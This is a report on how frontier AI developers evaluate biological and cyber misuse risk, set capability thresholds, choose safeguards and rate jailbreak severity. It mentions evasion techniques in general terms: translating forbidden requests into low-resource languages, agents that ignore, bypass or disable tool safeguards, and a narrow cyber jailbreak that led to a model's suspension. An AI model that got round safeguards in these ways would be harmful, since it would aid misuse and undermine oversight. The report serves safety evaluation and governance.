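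One explanation is that the benchmark measures how well a model answers experts' questions, and novices ask different ones. Novices may not know the technical terms, recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Forty per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image, although interpreting images is a large part of the virology test. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to copy from a video than from a description.

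More practice with the models does not seem to have helped, at least in the amounts people had, since those who used them more were no more successful at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, confidence in AI fell among people who had access to it and rose among those who didn't.

The models most likely gave a modest benefit, though the data don't rule out no benefit. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the difference was significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4,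 with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The main comparison was weak because so few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of 53, 58.5 and 42 per cent on the three core tasks without AI. Multiplying these gives a 13 per cent chance of completing all three, which the team raised to 18.8 per cent because people who can grow cells are more likely to manage the virus as well. The actual rate was about a third of that. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Panels of specialists and skilled forecasters also guessed too high, at 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Many had expected the cell task to be hard to learn without a mentor, but it turned out to be easier than the team had assumed. These misjudgements are awkward for any working group that relies on expert judgement to decide where novices fail.

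FMF was one of the trial's three funders, and its executive director sat on the advisory board, which advised on the design and authorised publication. The researchers also thanked staff of all six member companies for help with design and operations. A finding of little uplift suits those companies, so the arrangement deserves scrutiny. But the protections were good. The team registered its main outcome before the trial began, those judging the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the funders had no authority over the design. The team did lower the standard for success in the virus task after the trial ended, but before anyone on the team knew the results by group.

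This may be the strongest argument for doing such work jointly. A trial of this size is too slow and costly to repeat for every new model, and its results are useful to every developer. FMF had already suggested running studies like this periodically to estimate risk across the industry, with companies applying the results to comparable models. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

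### When two companies tested each other's models

Rivals can also compare methods by testing each other's models. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own internal tests on each other's publicly released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. The tests mainly covered behaviours such as flattering users, inventing facts or cooperating with misuse, and did not measure biological uplift.

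Results on the tests for invented facts depend heavily on how answers are scored. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more errors. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, suppose one model answers 30 and gets 24 right, while another answers 90 and gets 54 right. The second model gives more correct answers, but it also makes 36 errors to the first model's 6. Two companies could each honestly find that their own model did better if one scored by correct answers and the other by errors.

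The companies cautioned against exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models much better than its rival's. A tester who has spent months with a model knows which prompts bring out its abilities and may underrate the abilities of an unfamiliar model. In tests of dangerous capabilities, that error would make a rival's model look safer than it is. Exchanging models therefore works best if the companies also share advice on how to prompt them and agree beforehand how to count a refusal.

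### Other languages and other tools

In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published two briefs on dangers that testing a single model on its own and in English can miss. Developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and some people who want to misuse a model translate a forbidden request into a language with little safety training, or mix several languages in one prompt. FMF's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) reports that most benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

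When a safeguard fails in a language such as Telugu, the fault may lie in the model or in the separate program that screens its answers. Developers need to test the model and the finished product separately to locate the fault. Translating an English test is also inadequate, because translation can change the meaning of a question and miss harms that have no English equivalent.

FMF also proposes measuring uplift against a separate baseline in each language, built from what a person could find by searching in that language. If information is easy to find in English but hard to find in another language, a model that supplies it gives much more uplift to someone who reads only the other language. A test in English would show almost no uplift from the same information. Doing this well would be expensive, since each test needs people who are both native speakers and specialists in the risk.

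Automatic marking would lower the cost, but it isn't yet reliable. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, government bodies from several countries tried more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The automatic markers disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The human marks were also imperfect. The institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* lists subjective grading and a lack of detailed, standard marking rules among the work's limitations.

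The other brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), is about AI agents, models that can plan, remember and operate other software by themselves. The specialised AI tools that biologists use for tasks such as designing molecules are often difficult to operate. Testing such a tool alone might suggest that only experts could misuse it, and testing the general model alone might show that it can't design anything dangerous. But an agent that chooses the tool, prepares its inputs and interprets the results could let someone with no expertise in biology or in the tool use it. The brief cites an early assessment by the research organisation RAND in which agents could already do some of the work of selecting and operating tools. It also cites RAND experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a single tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore,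 bypass or disable them.

FMF concludes that developers should evaluate agents and tools in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five agents and 20 tools make 100 pairs, and if an agent can use any two tools together, there are another 950 combinations. No company will test them all. FMF recommends concentrating on the tools that contribute most to design and engineering and considering each tool's maturity. This is sensible, but it leaves each developer to draw up its own list. The biology group would be a natural place to agree on a shared list, and its members could then divide the testing.

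## Agreeing on thresholds

A company that tests a model has to decide how much ability is too much. It should decide before the results arrive, because by then its staff have spent months on the model and want to release it. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have published thresholds. FMF has twice tried to work out what these thresholds have in common, first in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) and then in a February 2026 report on advanced cyber risks.

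### Four kinds of threshold

A compute threshold, a limit on the processing power used to train a model, is the easiest kind to apply because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts and nobody has to run a test. But compute is a poor guide to danger, since a model trained on biology papers and another trained on film scripts could use the same amount. Some laws still rely on compute thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, depends on them. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy on severe risks, does not.

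A risk threshold sets a numerical limit on the harm itself. For example, a company might refuse to release any model that raises the yearly chance of an attack killing over 1,000 people by more than 1 in 100,000. Risk thresholds come closest to what the public cares about, but nobody can calculate the risk reliably. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from records of how frequently components have failed. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), estimates of the risk from frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from consulting experts.

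With an outcome-based threshold, the company describes a harmful event, such as an amateur making a biological weapon with a model's help, and then tests how much the model would help someone cause it. Meta uses outcome-based thresholds. They keep attention on real harm, but a realistic and complete set of scenarios is hard to write.

A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do, such as designing a new pathogen with pandemic potential by itself. This has become the usual choice for biology. The Frontier Model Forum explains it as a compromise, because an ability is easier to measure than a risk and a better sign of danger than compute. A company can test an ability in-house within weeks. To estimate a risk, it would also have to guess how many people want to commit mass murder and how many of them the police would catch. A capability threshold doesn't account for those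 numbers, so it can't show by itself how worried anyone should be.

For that reason, a company may still release a model that it finds has crossed the threshold. FMF describes two decisions. The company first asks whether the model could enable extreme harm if released without extra safeguards. If it could, the company adds safeguards and then asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Most of what FMF's members have agreed on concerns the first decision.

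### One scenario in six wordings

FMF found that the six companies' biology thresholds were "slight variations" on a single idea. A model matters when it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them. FMF calls this an emerging consensus, and says that experts from universities, industry and government took part in the discussions behind it. (Whether FMF's meetings brought the companies together, or the companies would have got there anyway, is a separate question.)

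The table compares the texts as of May 2025. Microsoft's and Meta's baselines come from FMF's report on risk taxonomy and thresholds.

| Company | Who gets the help | Compared with what | How reliable the result must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other public research or tools | They can "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background, funding and up to a year | Online resources of 2023 | Not stated |
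| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced" actor | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill | What existing tools, including other frontier models, already allow | They can "consistently" carry out complex laboratory protocols |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor at its Critical level, a medium-skilled one at High | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models | Not stated |
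| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated |

Some of these variations are substantial. Google DeepMind described its actor by resources, while the others used skill or training. The two don't always go together, since an unemployed virologist has few resources and a rich sect may have no biologists. Anthropic's threshold covered help with obtaining, producing "or" deploying a weapon, but Amazon's required the amateur to be able to produce "and" deploy one. A model that helped only with production could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's.

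The companies also differ on whether a model's help must be reliable. If a model let an amateur succeed once in 20 attempts, where almost nobody had succeeded before, that could well count as significant assistance, but few people would call it reliable. The names of the levels can also confuse readers, because one company's "High" may describe the same ability as another's "Critical". OpenAI put help for novices at its High level and kept Critical for experts making highly dangerous new threats or for machines working without people. Microsoft put help for low-skilled people at Critical.

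The companies agreed on which threats to worry about but had not agreed on where to set the threshold. The agreement on threats is still useful, because their biologists are all studying amateurs and known weapons and can compare findings.

### What the companies have rewritten since

At least two of the six have since changed their wording. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. In the version in force from 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for known weapons covers AI that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to create or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. This threshold no longer includes the 2023 baseline, the assumptions about funding and a year of work, or radiological and nuclear weapons. The "or" before deployment is now "and", which, read literally, makes the threshold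 harder to cross. The weapons must also now have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

Anthropic also now lists beside each threshold what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because a developer that stopped while others carried on might leave the world less safe.

Google made more substantive changes. Google DeepMind (2025) announced sharper definitions in September 2025. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold only if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A footnote defines the baseline, which was missing in 2025, as a world without generative AI. Google has also added a lower "tracked" level for models that create a material risk of attacks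 causing significant but not severe harm. It applies safeguards at this level too, in proportion to the risk, so a model could be subject to them well before it reached the level recorded in FMF's table.

In May 2025 both companies referred to models that could "significantly assist" somebody, but only Anthropic still uses the word "significantly". OpenAI seems to have changed least. Its framework for legal compliance, published in May 2026, describes the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Companies revise these policies as they learn more, and FMF could not reasonably ask them to stop. But a consensus will weaken if nobody maintains it, and FMF's table is accurate only as of May 2025.

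### The same result against three baselines

The choice of baseline can change the verdict on a model even when everyone agrees about the test. Suppose researchers know how often amateurs complete some dangerous procedure. With the resources of 2021, 5 per cent succeed. With those of 2023, 8 per cent do, and with today's public tools 18 per cent do. With the new model, 20 per cent succeed. (All the figures are invented.)

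| Baseline | Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources of 2021 | 5% | 20% | 4 | 15 points |
| Resources of 2023 | 8% | 20% | 2.5 | 12 points |
| Today's public tools | 18% | 20% | about 1.1 | 2 points |

If "significant" means at least doubling the success rate, the model crosses the threshold against either of the older baselines but not against today's tools. If it means tripling, the model crosses the threshold only against the 2021 baseline. Under their policies as of May 2025, OpenAI would have used the first row, Anthropic the second, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft something like the third. The five companies' safety teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same figures without any of them making a mistake.

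Google's current baseline, a world without generative AI, would add a fourth row. That world still has today's search engines, scientific papers and instructional videos, so amateurs might do a little better in it than in 2021. It is also the easiest of the historical or imaginary baselines to test. Hong and colleagues came close in their trial with novices, whose control group had only the internet. Researchers can't give volunteers the internet of 2021, so a company that uses a 2021 baseline has to estimate what people could have done then, or reuse the results of an old control group that had different volunteers and perhaps a different laboratory.

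### Should the baseline move?

The argument for a fixed baseline year is that a moving baseline can hide a growing danger. If public tools improve as fast as new models do, each model will look harmless beside them, even as amateurs become more capable. FMF calls this "risk creep". Suppose each new public model multiplies an amateur's chance of success by 1.1. Eight releases in a row would more than double that chance (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14), though no single release would come close. A careless developer can speed this up by releasing something dangerous, which makes everyone else's models add less by comparison.

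The argument for a moving baseline starts from what a company can affect. In the example, a developer that withheld its model would prevent a rise from 18 to 20 per cent. It could not undo the earlier rise from 5 to 18 per cent, some of which may have nothing to do with AI. A developer held to the standards of 2021 would face restrictions that its rivals avoided, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that any company could sustain this for long without industry-wide standards.

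Both arguments are right, because they concern different decisions. Governments and the public need to know that amateurs now succeed 20 per cent of the time instead of 5, whoever is responsible. Someone deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know about the 2-point difference. A company that has the figures could easily publish both comparisons, and requiring this would be an obvious rule for FMF's members to agree on. It would also remove the temptation to pick the more convenient baseline.

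Some company policies already combine the two. Google measures a model against a world without generative AI to decide whether it has reached a threshold. When deciding whether to release the model, Google may also consider what other companies' public models can do and how well protected they are. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If that small addition is a major reason for going ahead, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both explicitly approve the risk report.

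OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that doing so would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the rival. In its policy at the time, Anthropic similarly promised to stay more conservative than the other developer. These promises still let a company settle just above the least careful developer, so their strength depends on how careful that developer is.

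As an alternative, FMF has suggested that each developer keep its standards at least as strict as those prevailing in the industry, and share enough about its safeguards for others to do the same. That might work among six companies that already talk to each other. But if the industry's prevailing standards are too low, the agreement would do nothing to raise them.

### What the biology brief leaves open

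All the thresholds FMF compared described the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". FMF accepts that developers still have to use their own judgement about how much uplift that means, and suggests that they might agree on a definition later.

A numerical threshold would help only somewhat. If the six companies had agreed beforehand that "significant" meant doubling, they still could not have determined from the trial with novices whether those models had crossed the threshold, because the plausible effects ranged from a hindrance to more than a doubling. They would need either much larger trials or a rule about what to do when the result is uncertain.

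The brief contains no such rule. FMF accepts that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. It does list five abilities that would be strong signs of trouble:

- expert-level reasoning about ideas for biological threats;
- help with acquiring materials and equipment;
- help with designing and formulating a weapon, for example by fixing a protocol that has gone wrong;
- help with releasing it;
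- carrying out biological research without human help.

For each ability, testers should check whether the model performs "significantly better" than the baseline resources, so the evidence meant to settle the question relies on the same undefined word, "significantly". FMF also doesn't say how many of the five abilities a model must have to cross the threshold. If a model had three, one company could reasonably declare the threshold crossed, and another could reply that an amateur would still fail without the other two.

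A company that must show its model is safely below a threshold will act earlier than one that waits for proof that the model is above it. Anthropic adopted the first approach in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. This approach is more cautious, but it can be hard to apply as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed another threshold, on automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out that it had was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

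Anthropic, which published the first of these frameworks in 2023, has since said that it can't specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It also concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. These statements suggest that three years of experience have made it look harder to decide what counts as adequate evidence.

The brief has the least detail on skilled actors. FMF found full consensus only on the need to measure how much models help people with little skill. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also considered help for highly trained people, and Anthropic had a threshold for state programmes with expert teams, but FMF listed nothing similar for Amazon or Google. The brief's table includes only agreed thresholds, so the companies' own policies may go further.

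There are far fewer experts than amateurs, but each expert is much more likely to succeed in making a weapon. Imagine 1,000 malicious amateurs who each have a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and ten malicious experts who each have a 10 per cent chance. Each group can be expected to produce one weapon. A model that doubles everyone's chances adds one expected weapon from each group, and the experts' weapon might well be more harmful. A company that tests only how much its model helps amateurs would miss half of the increase.

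Anthropic's present threshold for new weapons is meant to fill this gap. A model crosses it if it lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities do work that, with only the AI models of 2023, would require one of the few hundred best specialists in the world. The weapon must be able to cause consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. This threshold is much more precise than "significant uplift", but it would be extremely difficult to test in a controlled trial, because an experiment on the scale of the one with novices would need a large share of those specialists.

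### Thresholds for cyber attacks

In February 2026 FMF repeated the exercise for hacking and found agreement on two thresholds. One is again whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise, here to conduct sophisticated attacks. The other is whether an AI system can carry out an entire attack without human intervention. Such a system would not be limited by the speed of human attackers and could attack many targets at once without stopping.

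The next table shows each company's threshold wording as of January 2026. If a company has several levels, the table includes only the highest. A zero-day is a software flaw that defenders do not yet know about.

| Company | Person the model helps | What must become possible |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone with an undergraduate's grasp of hacking | Finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
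| Anthropic | Not stated | Greatly enhanced or automated destructive attacks, for example through new zero-days or complex malware |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | High-impact attacks that add expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta | Not stated | Automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, zero-day attacks that outpace defenders, or fraud on a scale that does widespread economic damage |
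| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor, or an expert with ample resources | Exploiting major flaws (low-skilled), or new and effective strategies against hardened targets (expert) |
| OpenAI | None needed | Working zero-days in many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal |

The consensus on helping amateurs looks weaker here than in biology. In the wording that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) prints, only Amazon and Microsoft specify a person's skill. Amazon describes someone who has already studied the subject, and Microsoft describes a low-to-medium-skilled attacker at the level below Critical. The other companies may have amateurs in mind, but the six texts alone suggest that the companies are mainly worried about automation and zero-days, which FMF says nearly every company treats as a major marker.

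Skilled attackers are again poorly covered. FMF observes that the frameworks generally give little coverage to state-backed hacking groups, although these may be able to do the greatest harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. It is also unclear whether a company should add up the small amounts of help a model gives to many people. If a model made 100,000 petty criminals slightly better at hacking, together they might overwhelm defenders, even if it didn't enable any one of them to carry out a major attack.

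The companies' evidence is as hard to compare as their thresholds. FMF lists five warning signs: help with planning an attack, finding a new zero-day, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. It also lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited in their reports on cyber abilities. Seven were each cited by only one of the six companies. The other two, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, were each cited by three, and SWE-bench Verified tests ordinary software repair. FMF describes the list as incomplete, but so little overlap suggests that the companies rarely use the same benchmarks.

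Even a shared exercise may not produce comparable scores, because testers have no standard set of hacking tools and other enhancements to give the model. The same model might fail with one company's tools and succeed with another's.

### When defenders need the same ability

Very few people have a legitimate reason to make a dangerous biological virus, but in computer security, defenders look for the same flaws as attackers so that they can repair them first. A model will cross a threshold defined by the ability to find zero-days at about the time it becomes most useful to the people protecting hospitals and power stations. If the company responds by withholding the model, those people can't use it.

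The harm from a model that can find software flaws depends on how quickly people install repairs, as well as on the model's ability. Suppose widely used software contains 100 serious flaws, and attackers without AI find ten of them a year. With a new model, they could find 60 per cent of whatever flaws remain. If defenders get the model first and repair 80 flaws, attackers find 12 of the remaining 20, hardly more than before. But if defenders repair only 30, attackers find 42.

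A good cyber threshold would therefore take defenders into account. Meta's does so directly, since one of its outcomes is that a model finds and exploits flaws "before defenders can find and patch them". Google reasons similarly in recommending how closely developers should guard their models against theft. It argues that the possibility of automated cyber-defence makes very costly protection unnecessary, but notes that defences against some biological and chemical threats are hard to build. The common tests, however, reveal little about how a model's attacks would fare against defenders. Even cyber ranges, which imitate a whole computer network, usually have nobody defending the network, as FMF acknowledges.

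Several thresholds also depend on a security standard that changes over time. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI refer to targets that are "hardened" or follow best practice, and the Frontier Model Forum found limited agreement on what that means. Security improves, so a network that counted as hardened in 2024 may be an easy target two years later. If a model breaks into it, evaluators could disagree about whether the model has a critical ability or only beat obsolete defences. The Forum's members employ many of the people best qualified to write a common description of a hardened target, which would be easier than defining "significant".

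### Would other companies have called GPT-6 Astra critical?

OpenAI provided the first real test of the highest cyber level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. By 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level.

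In less than four weeks, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out the ability to assigning the level. Its first announcement, on 7 August, also shows how the burden of proof works in practice, since a company that waited for firm evidence would have had nothing to announce that day.

If Astra meets OpenAI's definition, it would probably reach Microsoft's Critical level too, because a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction would enormously help an unskilled person who typed the instruction. It would very likely meet Amazon's threshold as well, but this would be less informative because that threshold is lower. A model would meet it by helping an undergraduate find and exploit valuable new flaws, so a weaker model than Astra might already have qualified.

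Google's judgment is harder to predict. Astra's uplift would surely be large compared with a world without generative AI, but Google's threshold also requires additional expected harm at severe scale, which depends on what attackers and defenders would do. Meta's judgment would depend partly on whether defenders could find and repair the flaws in time. Two companies could therefore accept all of OpenAI's test results and still disagree about whether Astra meets the threshold.

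Anthropic would reach no verdict on Astra under its current policy, in force since July, because the policy has no threshold for cyber attacks. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. FMF's January 2026 table does include an Anthropic threshold for cyber operations, which Astra would probably have crossed. Anthropic says that the policy is only one part of its approach to safety, so it might well restrict such a model on other grounds. Still, FMF reported consensus on two core thresholds in February, and by the summer the main framework of Anthropic, a founding member, lacked one of them.

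These are inferences from the wording, and a proper answer would require the other companies to test Astra themselves. The answer might also depend on when they tested it, because Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compare a model with what is already available. If Astra's full abilities became public and a rival then finished an equally capable model, the rival's model would add almost nothing to what attackers could already do. OpenAI's definition of Critical describes what a model can do without comparing it with other tools, so under that definition the second model would be as critical as the first.

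## Agreeing on safeguards and on how serious a failure is

A company whose model has crossed a threshold must choose safeguards and then decide whether they are good enough for release. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Frontier Mitigations* (June 2025) sets out five classes of safeguard against weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and models that act by themselves. Its brief *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) applies the same classes to biological weapons.

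### Five classes of safeguard

Some safeguards change the model itself, some work in the product around it, and some operate outside the AI company altogether.

| Class | Where it acts | Example in biology | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | The model, mostly during training | Leaving detailed protocols for engineering pathogens out of the training data | The same knowledge helps vaccine researchers, and a model may infer the missing parts |
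| Behavioural alignment | The model, after its main training | Training it to refuse requests about weapons | The ability is still there, and a jailbreak or further training can bring it out |
| Detection and intervention | The product | A program that screens requests and answers | It also blocks some legitimate science |
| Access control | The product | Releasing a new model first to a small group of verified researchers | Monitoring gets harder as more people gain access |
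| Supporting ecosystem | Other organisations | Helping firms that sell DNA to screen their orders | No law required screening when FMF wrote, and some firms did not do it |

The brief lists 15 technical safeguards and six that depend on other organisations. The Frontier Model Forum recorded whether its members' frameworks mention each technical safeguard. Only two, training a model to refuse and automatically monitoring requests and answers, appear in every framework. Seven more, including data filtering and staged release, appear in some. The remaining six technical safeguards are experiments or proposals.

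FMF labels the two universal safeguards "consensus", but a mention in a policy is weak evidence that a technique works. FMF warns that refusal training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its abilities intact. The companies may agree on refusals and monitoring mainly because they can add both to an already trained model. Data filtering is harder to agree on because a company must decide on it before training, and it may remove abilities that customers want.

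FMF notes that openly refusing an attacker may lead them to try approaches that are harder to detect, so a company might sometimes learn more by watching quietly. One experimental safeguard goes further and secretly gives suspected attackers slow or useless answers. But if the suspicion is wrong, a vaccine researcher, for example, could waste months on bad advice without knowing why. FMF left the choice between these approaches to further research.

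Its case for the fifth class is stronger. As training becomes cheaper, other developers will be able to build equally capable models with no safeguards, and the six companies' protections will matter less. A DNA supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops the customer no matter which model the customer used. AI developers can't run the screening, but they can tell suppliers what kinds of misuse they see and help build better screening software.

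### A list without a minimum

FMF says its taxonomy is not prescriptive and makes no claim about the best combination of safeguards. The June report likewise describes what members do or are researching. Neither document sets a minimum number of layers, a share of harmful requests that a filter must catch, or a level of remaining risk that would rule out release.

FMF comes closest to making a recommendation in the July brief, where it says that reducing risk often takes several layers of safeguards, that companies should choose them with specific threats in mind, and that checking whether they work is "critical". A company could follow this advice with just refusal training, one filter and a test of its own design.

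There are decent reasons for stopping there. Techniques that look promising may fail within a year, and the right safeguards depend on how a company releases its model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can screen every request, but one that publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can't force the people who download them to keep a filter on. A minimum that included monitoring would therefore have ruled out open release for any model above the threshold. Meta, an FMF member, has published the weights of many of its models, so the six companies would have had much more trouble agreeing to such a rule than to a list of options.

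### How a company can tell whether its safeguards work

The Frontier Model Forum describes tests of single safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter catches, and tests of the whole system together. An invented example shows why a company needs both. Suppose a model has three layers of protection and each misses one harmful request in ten. If the layers fail independently, one request in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three. If every layer misses the same requests, one in ten gets through. Tests of the separate layers would give the same results in both cases.

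It is hard to make safeguards independent of one another. FMF notes that a company can use a second copy of a model to screen the first. The two copies probably miss many of the same problems, so a different kind of filter or a human reviewer is more likely to catch what the model misses, though human review is slow.

FMF lists several ways to test the whole system: internal teams, specialist firms, academics with privileged access, public rewards for finding weaknesses, and exercises that set attackers against defenders. It reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have. This makes the results more conservative, because safeguards that hold against a tester with special access should also hold against an attacker without it. Safeguards may not hold for long, so FMF also recommends tracking their performance after release.

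Some developers have started to use such results to estimate the remaining risk. They need to know how much effort it takes to beat the safeguards and how many people would make that effort. Suppose 1,000 people a year want forbidden help, of whom 900 give up after a day, 90 after a week and ten after three months. Safeguards that take two days to beat stop 900 people, and safeguards that take two weeks stop 990, but the remaining ten may well be the most dangerous. Estimates of how long people persist would have to come from expert surveys or forecasting exercises, as FMF suggests, and the trial with novices showed how inaccurate these can be.

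A company can also set out its reasoning as a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. FMF cites Anthropic's report on the safeguards for Claude 4 as an example. Outsiders can at least look for weak steps in such an argument, but FMF does not ask its members to publish one.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

By the summer of 2026 the companies had a common vocabulary for safeguards but not for how serious a failure was. This gap had serious consequences in June, when the US government ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the shutdown followed "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". The think tank CNAS (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which can unlock answers on subjects as different as hacking and biological weapons, from those that work for only one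 or a few prompts. A jailbreak of the second, narrow kind can still be serious if what it unlocks is dangerous enough, but the government and the company had no agreed way of deciding whether this one was.

When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again, it published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks and explained its cyber filters in more detail. The filters sort requests into four groups. Anthropic tries to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both criminals and professionals do, such as breaking into a network to test it. It generally wants to allow lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems, and harmless work, such as repairing a known flaw. But it blocks many lower-risk requests and a few harmless ones as a safety margin. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

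A filter with a wide margin can block many honest requests because most people who ask about security are honest. Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests about security and 100 are malicious. A filter with a narrow margin catches 90 of these and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the honest requests, or 1,998. A wider margin catches 99 and wrongly blocks 10 per cent, or 9,990, so the company stops nine more malicious requests but turns away nearly 8,000 more honest ones.

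Access control would make the trade-off easier. Anthropic says it expects to block the high-risk professional work until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. The Frontier Model Forum classed user identity checks as experimental in a July 2025 taxonomy, and its publications list showed no revised version as of September 2026.

### Two scales, dimension by dimension

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among Anthropic's Glasswing partners, so at least four of FMF's six members had a part in the draft. In November 2026 FMF released the first version of its own scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says it is meant to give developers a common way to measure how serious attempts to bypass cyber safeguards are, so that they know which weaknesses need attention. Neither FMF nor Anthropic is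 reported to have said that one text came from the other. The resemblance could be due to the overlap in membership, or to both scales following a well-known model from software security.

The table compares Anthropic's draft with FMF's scale as Tom's Hardware describes it.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | FMF, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | *Capability gain*, from 0 (nothing beyond existing tools) to 4 (expert-level results, or a large boost to experts, with severe consequences) | *Capability gain*, from 0 (nothing beyond existing tools) to 3 (about what the model could do with no safeguards) |
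| How widely it works | *Breadth*: 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | *Capability scope*: 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack without redesign |
| How easy it is to use | *Ease of weaponization*: higher if the user needs less skill with AI models | *Ease of deployment*: 0 if an expert must steer it, 3 if a novice can set off an automated task |
| How easy it is to find | *Discoverability*: 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, full marks if it is public | *Ease of discovery*: 0 if it takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure, 3 if anyone can look it up |
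| How the scores combine | A sum gives a provisional level from 0 to 4, which the rater may raise but not lower | The scores for severity and likelihood add up to a rating from low to critical, with capability gain as a floor and a ceiling |

Both scales separate skill in hacking from skill in handling AI models. A jailbreak that needs an expert in prompting but produces attacks that would impress a professional hacker would score high on gain and low on ease of use. Anthropic also lowers the gain score if many of the model's answers are wrong, since the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the good ones. SecurityBrief UK notes that Anthropic also counts it as a gain when a jailbreak greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack requires, even if it unlocks nothing wholly new.

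Anthropic's top score for gain depends on how good the results are, while FMF's depends on how much of the model's full ability the jailbreak releases. This difference could change a rating. If a model is only slightly better than public tools, a jailbreak that removes every safeguard would match FMF's description of a 3 but fall well short of Anthropic's 4. If the model is no better than public tools, the same jailbreak seems to match FMF's descriptions of both 0 and 3. FMF presumably intends the 0 to apply, but it should say so explicitly in the final text.

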